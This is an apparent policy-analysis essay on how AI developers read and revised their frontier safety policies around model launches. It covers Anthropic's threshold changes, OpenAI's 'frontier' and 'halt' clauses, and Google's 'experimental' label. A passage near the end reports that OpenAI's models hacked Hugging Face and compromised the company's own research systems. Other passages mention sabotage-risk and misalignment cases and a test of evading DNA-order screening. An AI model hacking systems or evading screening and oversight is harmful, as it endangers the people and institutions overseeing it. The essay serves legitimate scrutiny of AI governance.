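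The published evidence about Anthropic's security is mixed. The company wrote that it had more than 100 security controls and that two people had to authorise any access to the weights, which should make it harder for an employee to steal them alone. It had also begun to limit how much data could leave its secure systems, which would slow a theft because weights are very large files. But Anthropic called these limits "preliminary" and said it would continue to improve its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats".

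The old wording makes the question harder to answer, because "most insider risk" could mean the risk from most employees or most of the total risk. If few employees had access to the weights, controls that covered only people without access might satisfy the first meaning. They would hardly satisfy the second, since the people with access are best placed to steal the weights.

There are innocent explanations. Until the revision, Anthropic may have relied on the temporary measures the old policy allowed, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, and found them too inconvenient to keep up. It may also have wanted a standard it could audit, since who has access is much easier to check than what counts as "most" risk. That would explain why Anthropic defined its terms, but not why its definitions excluded everyone who can request access.

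Anthropic most likely found, while preparing for the launch, that it did not meet the requirement in the old footnote or could not show that it did. A company that already met the standard would have had little reason to lower it that week. But this is an inference from the date and direction of the change, and Anthropic could refute it by showing that it met the version 2.1 standard on 13 May. The episode doesn't show that Opus 4 was dangerously insecure. Even the critic who raised the concern thought that the immediate stakes were fairly low and that most other companies' policies were worse.

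Readers soon argued about whether "insiders" in the new footnote also included employees of the cloud companies whose data centres run Claude. If so, the exclusion covers many more people than Anthropic's changelog suggests, since the company justified it by saying that few employees might be able to steal a model.

### OpenAI's revision and o3

Going by dates alone, OpenAI's timing looks even worse. It released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April, and released o3 on 16 April. But OpenAI releases models so often that outsiders could find a suspiciously close release for almost any date.

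The revision probably made little difference to whether OpenAI could release o3. OpenAI determined that o3 was below High in all three of the categories it had kept, so the new rules on safeguards for High models didn't apply. The revision could have mattered only for persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from the framework. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI would have had to assess how persuasive o3 was and withhold the model if it scored High after safeguards. The revision removed that requirement on 15 April, one day before the assessment was due. Nothing suggests that o3 would have failed it.

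Anthropic's footnote is therefore more worrying than OpenAI's revision, even though Anthropic made its change a week further ahead of launch than OpenAI did. Anthropic lowered a standard that applied directly to Opus 4, whereas most of OpenAI's changes had no effect on o3.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

The timing problem with GPT-4.1 involved a reading of the policy rather than a revision to it. OpenAI launched the model on 14 April 2025 without a system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), published the next day, quoted spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo as saying that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", so it would not get a separate card.

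On the same day, OpenAI promised in the announcement of its new framework to "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release". Whether OpenAI owed the public a report therefore depended on whether the model was "frontier", a term the company had not defined. GPT-4.1 launched a day before this promise, but "continue" implies that OpenAI already considered publishing these findings normal practice.

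The spokesperson's reading has some merit. GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model, since the company was about to release o3, which was better at difficult reasoning and did have a system card. If a company has thoroughly tested a stronger model, a full report on a weaker one may add little information about catastrophic risks.

But this reading doesn't fit well with the examples in the announcement. OpenAI listed six releases for which it had published findings: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. o3-mini was small and relatively cheap, and GPT-4o was nearly a year old and weaker than GPT-4.1 at some of the tasks OpenAI cared about. OpenAI reported on its launch page for GPT-4.1 that paid graders preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 to those built by GPT-4o 80% of the time.

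OpenAI could reply that the frontier moves, and that GPT-4o was a frontier model in 2024 but would not have been one in 2025. That definition is sensible, but readers had no way to know it was OpenAI's. It also leaves open how far a model must be behind the best one before it stops counting as frontier, which was the question with GPT-4.1.

There is no old text to compare in a case like this, but an outsider can still ask whether the release would have complied without the new reading. GPT-4.1's release would not have complied if it was a frontier model, because OpenAI had not published the findings that it said it published with every frontier release. Its only excuse was a definition that a spokesperson gave to a journalist after the launch. The reading was official, since a spokesperson speaks for the company, but it came very late.

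The report would have had some practical use for developers choosing a model for their products in April, who would have wanted to know how well GPT-4.1 resisted jailbreaks. The model reached ChatGPT on 14 May, a month after developers first got it. VentureBeat then reported that it had scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of jailbreak resistance, which was worse than o3 or the small GPT-4o-mini. It did much better, at 0.96, on jailbreak attempts written by people. These scores measure how well the model's protections hold up, not whether it can do anything catastrophic.

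OpenAI's reading of "frontier" was possible, and the stakes were modest. But the reading is weak evidence of what the company meant by the word before it had to explain why a model had no system card. The order of events was the same in February 2026, when OpenAI clarified its rule on misalignment safeguards on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experiment"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a short system card, 22 days later. The dates come from a timeline in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which the campaign group compiled to support a complaint:

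| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available free to anyone, without publishing any safety results |
| 3 April | Explained that it had not published a card because the release was "experimental" |
| 9 April | Told Fortune that it had tested the model internally before release, but did not answer direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested it |
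| 16 April | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, essentially the same model, with a card that did not mention outside testing |
| 28 April | Added to the card that "third party external testers" had taken part, without naming them |

Tulsee Doshi, who headed product for Gemini, gave Google's reasoning on 3 April. She said that in an experimental release, Google makes a model available in a limited way, collects feedback and improves the model before the production launch. She said Google would publish the card at that launch and had already run its safety tests. On this account, a public report was due at the production launch, and the weeks before it were part of development.

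That would be a reasonable way to treat a trial with a few hundred testers, but days before Doshi's explanation, Google had given the model to all of Gemini's free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. It did so because it wanted to get its "most intelligent model" into more people's hands as soon as possible. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that Google also advertised the model as its most capable yet. Unlike Larch's closed trial with forty hospital researchers, a free public release leaves little doubt that the word "deploy" applies.

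Sixty British lawmakers made this argument in an open letter that PauseAI published on 29 August 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The letter has since gained three more signatures. In *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (PauseAI, 2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, the lawmakers wrote that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to define deployment as public access, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and name the governments and outside groups that test each model.

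The lawmakers were right about the word, but their case that Google broke a promise is less straightforward. They relied on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, rather than on Google's own safety policy. There, Google promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google said it had done so, and the passages quoted in the letter set no deadline for publishing the results. In its background document, PauseAI claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of this commitment.

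Its stronger complaint is about a separate promise to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in testing. Google did not explain this when Fortune asked or when Google updated the card. It still hadn't named the testers after the experimental phase ended, so the "experimental" label can't excuse the omission.

The label mattered a great deal for the missing card, because without it Google had a public model and no public safety report, much like OpenAI with GPT-4.1. Google eventually published a report, so the label delayed it by about three weeks instead of removing the need for it. But since the Preview was essentially the same model, Google can't easily argue that it was waiting for the product to change. Outsiders also had the most reason to want information about the model during those three weeks, when the least was available.

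Google's 2026 Frontier Safety Framework leaves less room for this argument, because it separates external from internal deployment. A free public release is external whatever Google calls it. This distinction comes close to the definition the lawmakers asked for, but the framework governs when Google must approve a model's safeguards, not when it must publish a model card.

### The same test in 2026

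Anthropic's revision of 26 May 2026 closely resembles the one from the previous May. Two days before releasing Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, meaning ones that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors" make and use such weapons. In version 3.3, the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts.

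Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross, since a model could help a team of weapon makers in many ways without replacing its rarest expert. He also noted that in its policy Anthropic correctly called the change a revision, but in the model's system card it called the change a clarification. Calling it a clarification implies that the old threshold already required a model to replace an expert, when it required only significant help.

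It is harder to establish whether Opus 4.8 needed the change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model concluded that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond Claude Mythos Preview, which was more capable overall. By that argument, if Mythos Preview was below the old threshold, Opus 4.8 would be too. But this works only if Opus 4.8 is no better than Mythos Preview at anything that matters for weapons. A forum post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, listed two relevant tests on which Opus 4.8 did better, one about evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA and one about predicting the behaviour of RNA. Anthropic discounted both results. The post's author would have preferred new evaluations, partly because the threshold had changed.

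Anthropic could have released Opus 4.8 even if it had crossed the old threshold, because version 3.0 no longer required the company to hold such a model back. A policy that forbids less is harder to break, so the old-text test is less informative than it was in 2025.

The revision may have mattered more in September, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of "functionally replacing rare expert talent", and it gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. A model that nearly replaces a rare expert could easily give a weapons team significant help, which was all the old wording required. A revision can therefore pass the test at the nearest release but fail it at a later one, so outsiders should repeat the comparison for each new model until the old wording no longer seems relevant.

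Anthropic published version 3.1 of its safety policy five days before it announced Mythos Preview. The new version ruled out the reading that doubling researchers' productivity would cross the threshold for automating AI research. Mythos Preview was more likely to double researchers' productivity than to meet the test Anthropic kept. But readers had asked about the ambiguity, and crossing the threshold would not by itself have stopped the release under either version. The new definition may have spared Anthropic an awkward announcement, but the release probably would not have been delayed without it.

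The most important date may be 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its old policy with version 3.0. According to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic made the first early version of the model available for internal use the same day. A forum thread, *joanv's Shortform*, raised the question of whether that internal release would have violated the previous policy.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy might have prevented the company from storing or deploying Mythos Preview with ASL-3 protections. It allowed this only after Anthropic had confirmed that a model was sufficiently far from the next set of thresholds, which included giving substantial help to a state weapons programme. Anthropic was already struggling to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a lower threshold, automating the work of a junior researcher, and Mythos Preview was significantly more capable. Anthropic could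 have met the requirement for that lower threshold with a written case about misalignment, and it had reviewed the model's alignment before giving it to staff. The higher thresholds would have been a more serious obstacle, but after the policy was rewritten, Anthropic no longer had to show that the model was far from them.

On the other hand, Anthropic didn't write version 3.0 in response to Mythos Preview. Holden Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for a year, since February 2025. The long drafting period is good evidence that the company wanted the new policy for other reasons, but it doesn't show that the publication date was a coincidence, since the company could choose that date at the end. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the assessment that Anthropic would have written under version 2.2.

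There was also a dispute about late documentation for the same model. According to *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, another forum post, version 3.0 required Anthropic to publish a discussion of some internally used models within 30 days. Staff began using the model on 24 February, so the deadline would have been 26 March, but Anthropic first announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The post also presents evidence that outside partners had the model well before the announcement.

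Whether Anthropic was late depends on its own judgment of the model. The rules covered an internal model only if Anthropic judged that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, or used it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The company could say that it hadn't reached that judgment by late February. As with Google's "experimental" label, the developer's own classification determined when the time limit began. Anthropic changed its rules on updates about individual models in version 3.3, so the current text won't show what it was required to tell the public in March.

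Anthropic has also given an example of good timing. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, without waiting to find that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. This was more than its policy strictly required, and Anthropic promised it before Opus 4.6 was released. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, determined that it had not crossed the threshold, and still published the report five days later.

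## Can outsiders check the reasons the developer gives?

A developer can publish an interpretation of its safety policy early, keep to it for years, and still be wrong. To judge whether the interpretation is right, outsiders have to examine the reasons for it, which they can do only if the reasons are specific enough to test.

Larch, for example, gave thirty students harmless laboratory tasks, let half of them use its model, and found the model below its threshold for helping novices. If it announced only that "extensive testing" supported this, nobody outside could usefully disagree. A checkable explanation would have five parts:

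1. The clause. Larch quotes the words it is applying, "substantial help".
2. The rival reading. Larch admits that "help" could mean working faster as well as succeeding more often, and explains why it counted only successes.
3. The evidence. Five of the fifteen students with the model finished the tasks, and so did five of the fifteen without it.
4. The test, fixed in advance. Larch published its plan for the trial a month before the trial began.
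5. The result that would have changed the conclusion. Larch wrote in the plan that a gap of three or more students would put the model over the threshold.

An outsider could now object that thirty students are too few, or ask how long each group took. The last two parts matter most, because a developer that picks its pass mark after seeing the scores can always choose one that gives the answer it wants. If Larch publishes the mark on the same day as the result, outsiders have to take its word that it chose the mark first.

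Anthropic has shown why it helps to publish a threshold early. In one of its biology trials, experts use a model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders count up to 18 critical failures. In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that an average below 4.5 failures would be an important signal of growing ability, and warned that it might change this threshold. In February 2026 it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it thought better represented the obstacles people face in a real laboratory. The change made no difference to Claude Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures. But users of Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of that model's system card, which is below the old threshold but above the new one. Anthropic's reason for the change may well be sound, since even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, but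 outsiders can question it only because the company had published the first threshold.

### How OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity comes fairly close to this standard. OpenAI began with its definition of a High model as one that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

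OpenAI then studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm by either route. It found that each had required three skills, and it used one test for each:

| Test | Skill | What the model has to do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional Capture the Flag | Finding and exploiting weaknesses | Break into deliberately vulnerable software, with success in any of 12 attempts counting | About equal | About equal |
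| CVE-Bench | Consistency | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications, with every attempt counting and no access to the source code | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Attacking from start to finish | Plan and complete attacks on simulated networks | 53% | 80% |

OpenAI called success on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so a model could pass them all and still fall short. It explained that Capture the Flag problems follow a script, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the Cyber Range has no defenders who might notice an attack and stop it.

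Every earlier model had failed at least one of the three tests, which helped OpenAI conclude that those models were below High. GPT-5.2-Codex, for instance, was not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High and treated the model as if it had reached that level. Readers can also tell that failing any one test would have kept the model below High.

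Because OpenAI published the result of every Cyber Range scenario, readers can check where the rise from 53% to 80% came from. Four of the fifteen scenarios were new. GPT-5.2-Codex failed all four, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed two. On the eleven older scenarios, the number of passes rose from eight to ten, so the overall rise isn't just a product of changing the test. OpenAI also reported 47% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, but it didn't run that model on the new scenarios, and the figure works out only if those four count as failures.

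The pass marks are the weakest part of the explanation. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex had met them all but did not say what they were. This matters most for CVE-Bench, the consistency test, where GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex were three percentage points apart. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. If GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High only because of this test, the pass mark lay somewhere in that gap, and outsiders would want to know when OpenAI chose it.

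OpenAI also published test results from Irregular, the outside security lab. GPT-5.3-Codex did better than GPT-5.2-Codex at simulated network attacks (86% against 68%), but slightly worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (72% against 75%) and about the same at evading detection (53% against 52%). With these figures and the zero on CyScenarioBench, a critic could make a decent case that the model was below High. OpenAI's more cautious conclusion still follows from its own rule, which was to assume High once it could not rule it out.

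Other parts of the same system card, such as the finding about long-range autonomy, are harder to check. OpenAI published a summary of the internal report on misuse safeguards that its Safety Advisory Group had relied on, leaving out details that might help attackers. Readers can follow why OpenAI treated the model as High, but they have much less information for judging whether its safeguards were good enough.

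### Could Claude replace a junior researcher?

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, for a model that could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights to its ASL-3 standard and write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own.

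Anthropic used to rule this out with automated tests of AI research skills. Like OpenAI's cyber tests, these tests could show that a model was below the threshold but not that it was above it. By November 2025 they had nearly stopped being useful. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on a set of research tasks where a score below 0.6 would have shown that it was below the threshold. Another task was to speed up the training of a small language model. A fourfold speedup would have matched an expert, and Opus 4.5 made the training run more than 16 times faster.

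Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 on the first test and achieved a 34-fold speedup on the second. It also made a piece of low-level AI code run 427 times faster with experimental supporting software, and 190 times faster with the usual software. Anthropic estimated that an expert would take about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. It wrote that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out the threshold, and it planned to drop them.

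OpenAI treated its model as High when the tests could no longer rule that out. Anthropic looked instead for other evidence that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. It had a reasonable argument for doing so, because the tests consisted of short, well-defined tasks, while a researcher has to manage vague projects that last for weeks. But its conclusion now rested mainly on asking its own staff:

| | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
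|---|---|---|
| Sample | 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | 16 technical staff, deliberately not only heavy users |
| Question | Can the model completely automate a junior researcher? | Is it more than 50% likely that, within three months, better tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher? |
| Rule for staying below the threshold | Fewer than half say yes, and the median estimate of the productivity boost is below threefold | None |
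| First answers | None thought it crossed the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | 11 said unlikely, 3 said likely, 2 said it was already possible |
| Median productivity gain | 100% (twofold) | 100% (twofold) |

Anthropic contacted the five people who hadn't answered "unlikely" about Opus 4.6. Some of their other answers seemed to contradict this one, such as doubts that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then gave the result as 0 of 16.

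In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3 but reacted to the use of a survey with "Yikes". He thought Anthropic's system for making such decisions had broken down, and that every other company's was worse.

The most detailed criticism came from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside the report. METR had seen the survey questions and found that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was zero, so sixteen such answers can't show that the probability is very low.

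METR also thought the wording might have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told respondents that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding on the threshold, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Following up only with people who had given alarming answers could have pushed the result the same way, although METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. One of the five had never directly said that the model was below the threshold, so the accurate result was that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer the question.

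Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR expected the company to correct the count and add that the question had asked only about "modest" improvements in tools. Anthropic had already conceded in the system card that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model". It had also explained its choice of sample, saying that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but that people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do. Anthropic also published the sabotage risk report it had promised in November, so it did much of what crossing the threshold would have required.

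Anthropic could have avoided the argument about the follow-up by keeping its November rule. Under that rule, Opus 4.6 would have stayed below the threshold without anyone changing an answer. Even if all five original answers counted as yes, they would make up 31% of the sample, well under half, and the median productivity boost was twofold, below the threefold limit. The rule was lenient, since seven of sixteen colleagues could have said yes without triggering it. But it was public before the second survey, so readers could have applied it themselves.

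### A new threshold with a new problem

Nineteen days after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the junior-researcher threshold with the one about compressing two years of AI progress into one. GovAI points out that Anthropic had previously defined its next higher threshold in roughly the same way, and that the company no longer promised to write the case about misalignment that the junior-researcher threshold had required. Anthropic therefore no longer had to determine whether a model had crossed the junior-researcher threshold, which it was finding very hard to do.

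The later versions of the new threshold look easier to check because outsiders can partly measure the pace of progress. In April 2026, Anthropic applied the threshold to Claude Mythos Preview using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to *Overview*, another summary of the model's system card, Anthropic found that progress had sped up by between 1.86 and 4.3 times, depending on where it placed the start of the change. The threshold requires a doubling, so most of that range is above it. Anthropic still determined that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than ever. Its main reason was that the model, which staff had used extensively in their daily work, did not seem close to being able to replace the company's researchers and engineers. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers.

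Outsiders can't fully check either reason. The main reason depends on Anthropic's own experience with the model, although the system card includes examples of the model's shortcomings. Anthropic was right to address whether AI caused the acceleration, because the threshold depends on that. But to check Anthropic's answer, outsiders would need to know what the advances were and how the researchers made them, which is the kind of information AI companies guard most closely.

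Anthropic surveyed its staff again, and one of 18 thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher. Surveys about productivity are also hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed the fourfold figure in its title. Its author believed well-informed employees would put the acceleration closer to 1.5 times, but still considered capturing staff views, probably with a survey, one of the best methods currently available. The problems with the Opus 4.6 survey came mostly from how Anthropic designed and reported it, which a company can fix.

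### What a risk report must contain

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced risk reports, which the company must publish every three to six months. For each model covered, Anthropic must describe the threats it considered, its test results and other evidence, and its safeguards and how well they work. It must then estimate the remaining risk from each threat, discuss whether it has crossed the relevant thresholds, and explain why the benefits justify the overall risk. It must also list noteworthy cases where its practice differed from what it described in the previous report.

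Regular reports make Anthropic's interpretations of its safety policy easier to check because the company has to take a position on its thresholds each time, including any it would rather not discuss. Readers can also compare each report with the next, including its promises about safeguards, which Anthropic must either keep or admit to having changed.

However, Anthropic's policy lets it remove material from the public version for reasons including but "not limited to" legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The intellectual property reason covers technical details of models and training methods, which could include the research advances behind Mythos Preview.

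Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now requires the company to disclose that each redaction exists and aim to justify it briefly, though Anthropic warns that many justifications will be "very high-level". Readers can at least see whether a redaction falls in the middle of an important argument. The same version requires the company to share the complete text with at least 200 employees, rather than all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. But it also relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much, and fewer of them can now compare that version with the complete text.

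Anthropic calls a report "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree" with its conclusions. This is a good definition, but it has little effect for most models, because a significantly redacted report must have outside review only if it also covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

The redaction rules also don't apply to evidence that Anthropic never put in the report. METR noted that the February 2026 report relied substantially on unpublished material, including internal research tests, monitoring data and the staff survey, which Anthropic had only summarised. An unredacted report can therefore still be hard to check. GovAI welcomed the reports but concluded that they still largely depend on what Anthropic chooses to say about itself.

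### When the evidence has to stay secret

Some secrecy is justified. A full account of how a model helped experts plan a biological weapon could help someone build one, and a list of the attacks that OpenAI's monitoring misses would mainly help attackers. Publishing test questions can also spoil a test, because later models may learn the answers in training. OpenAI wrote one of its biological tests, a set of questions about laboratory skills, with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and has never published it, which helps keep the scores meaningful.

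Readers can still check, without secret evidence, whether the developer answered the question in its policy. A failure to do so is easy to miss in a long document such as the system card for Opus 4.6, which is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic concluded there that the model did not cross the junior-researcher threshold. But the policy in force required it to show that the model was *sufficiently far* from the threshold, and Anthropic wrote that "the margin to the threshold is unclear". Given that wording, it should probably have treated the model as having crossed. The practical difference was small, since ASL-3 security was already in place and the sabotage report was on its way.

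METR found another missing step in the risk report. Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research. METR replied that progress could still accelerate enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction. Even strong evidence against full automation doesn't rule out that acceleration.

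A reader can also compare a developer's successive documents to see whether a test, sample or pass mark changed, and whether that change would have altered the result for the same model. The published totals should agree with the detailed results. Anyone who read both the summary and the survey section of the Opus 4.6 card could see the change from five worrying answers to none.

Finally, readers can ask whether the secrecy fits the reason given for it. The questions in a virology test may need to stay secret, but the pass mark usually doesn't. Anthropic could also have published the wording of its staff survey without endangering anyone. The public learned that the lowest possible answer was "<50% chance" only because METR quoted it, about three months after the model's release.

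## Is a reading more credible when it costs the developer something?

Even when a developer keeps its evidence secret, outsiders can often see what it gave up because of how it read the policy. For example, it may have delayed a release, stopped a training run, or given customers less than they expected.

Suppose Larch decides that lending its model to forty hospital researchers would count as deployment, and cancels the trial. A company that picked readings to suit its business would seldom pick that one, so Larch probably believes it. American courts reason similarly when they admit certain second-hand statements that were damaging to the speaker, because people rarely say such things unless they believe them.

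A reading that disadvantages the developer can still be wrong, since Larch may sincerely misread its own sentence. The loss also has to result from the reading. If Larch postpones the trial for six weeks and cites its policy, but a fire has closed its data centre for five of those weeks, the reading accounts for only one week of the delay. Larch may even gain more than it lost if newspapers then call the model too powerful to release.

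All of these complications arise with OpenAI's Astra. In August 2026 the company concluded that Astra might have reached Critical, the highest level in its policy, which requires it to halt development. OpenAI slowed development, then released the model less than four weeks later.

### "Halt further development"

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

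"Halt" most naturally means stopping altogether. METR describes clauses of this kind as commitments to halt a model's development if dangerous abilities emerge before the developer can put protections in place. More loosely, "halt" could mean stopping only the work that lacks protection. OpenAI's own text gives this reading some support. It also requires safeguards for Critical models "during development", which implies that development can continue, and its Safety Advisory Group is supposed to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". But the first passage could describe what happens after the halt ends, and the second is about safeguards for a proposed release.

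"Specified" is a strange word here because, taken literally, OpenAI only has to write the standard, which it could do quickly, not meet it. A separate rule would still require adequate safeguards during development, so the halt seems to be for the period when OpenAI doesn't yet know how much protection is enough. The clause also leaves open whether OpenAI must publish the standard. If a confidential memo is enough, outsiders can't tell when the halt may end, though there are good reasons to keep some security details private. Only the cybersecurity row has "standards" after "security controls". The extra word may indicate a general rule for all Critical models rather than a list of measures for one of them, or it may be a mistake.

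"Development" could mean only the training that makes a model more capable, or it could also include testing, internal use and preparations for release. The narrower meaning is better, because OpenAI has to test a dangerous model to learn what safeguards it needs.

The most sensible reading of the whole clause is therefore that OpenAI must stop making a Critical model more capable until it has a written standard for protecting such models. Meanwhile it can keep testing the model and building safeguards.

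It is less clear when the halt begins. The row describes a model that has reached Critical, but elsewhere OpenAI calls for "extreme caution" with models it only forecasts will reach that level. In the same passage, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It rated Astra Critical without publishing that update, which would have been the natural place to specify the standard.

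### From July to September

The slowdown began with the Hugging Face incident in July. Besides hacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's models had compromised parts of the company's own research systems, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Astra was not involved.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Paused research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them case by case |
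| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused Astra work that lacked its new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, its largest planned training run still on hold, and monitoring that added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical, and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
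| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's announcement of 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, describes new controls, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and better protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, even during training.

The pauses affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it practise tasks and rewarding good results. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that some Astra training and evaluations already met its new requirements, while "a significant number of workloads" remained paused.

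### Was this a halt?

OpenAI never stopped all training of Astra for the time it suspected a Critical rating, so this was not a full halt. Its August announcement described its controls as steps "so that further development of this model happens safely and securely". The framework uses the same phrase, "further development", after the word "halt".

OpenAI could argue that it didn't have to halt until it confirmed the rating on 1 September, by which time it had specified its safeguards. On this view, everything it paused in August was voluntary. But in February, OpenAI applied the High rules to GPT-5.3-Codex because it couldn't rule out that level. It would also be odd if a company could keep making a model more capable for weeks while suspecting that it was already Critical.

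OpenAI could also argue that no halt was necessary because it had written the standard by 7 August, when it referred to "strengthened security control requirements". But on 18 August it described having "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the weeks since the Hugging Face incident. It later explained that it had held back its larger runs for longer while it "established higher bars" for the safety and security of their training environment, so the standard for some of the most important work was apparently still unfinished in August.

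The nearest thing to a public specification is a passage headed "Safeguards required for critical capabilities" in the 1 September announcement. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra against hardened systems and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself. These are goals, since OpenAI doesn't say how robust or how rapid the safeguards must be. OpenAI published them four days after restarting the large run, so the restart came too early if "specified" means specified in public.

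OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model, contains much more detail. It describes three catastrophes that the safeguards should help prevent: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems with losses in the billions. Four private firms tried to jailbreak the model and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. But the card mostly describes what OpenAI did for Astra and doesn't specify what the next Critical model would need.

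The card's section on safeguards is a public summary of an internal report that the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership used to decide that Astra was safe enough to launch. That report, or some other internal document, may contain a proper standard. OpenAI didn't quote the halt clause, or give a date on which it had satisfied the clause, in any of its three announcements before the release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the company's protections from research to release, but it can't show what the company had specified in August.

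Commentators disagreed about how much OpenAI had slowed down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks, and contrasted it with Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* said the slowdown was not a freeze, because most research, product work and deployment continued, and called OpenAI's preferred word, "pacing", deliberately fuzzy. Both descriptions are fair, because OpenAI did more than its rivals had done in public but did not halt development.

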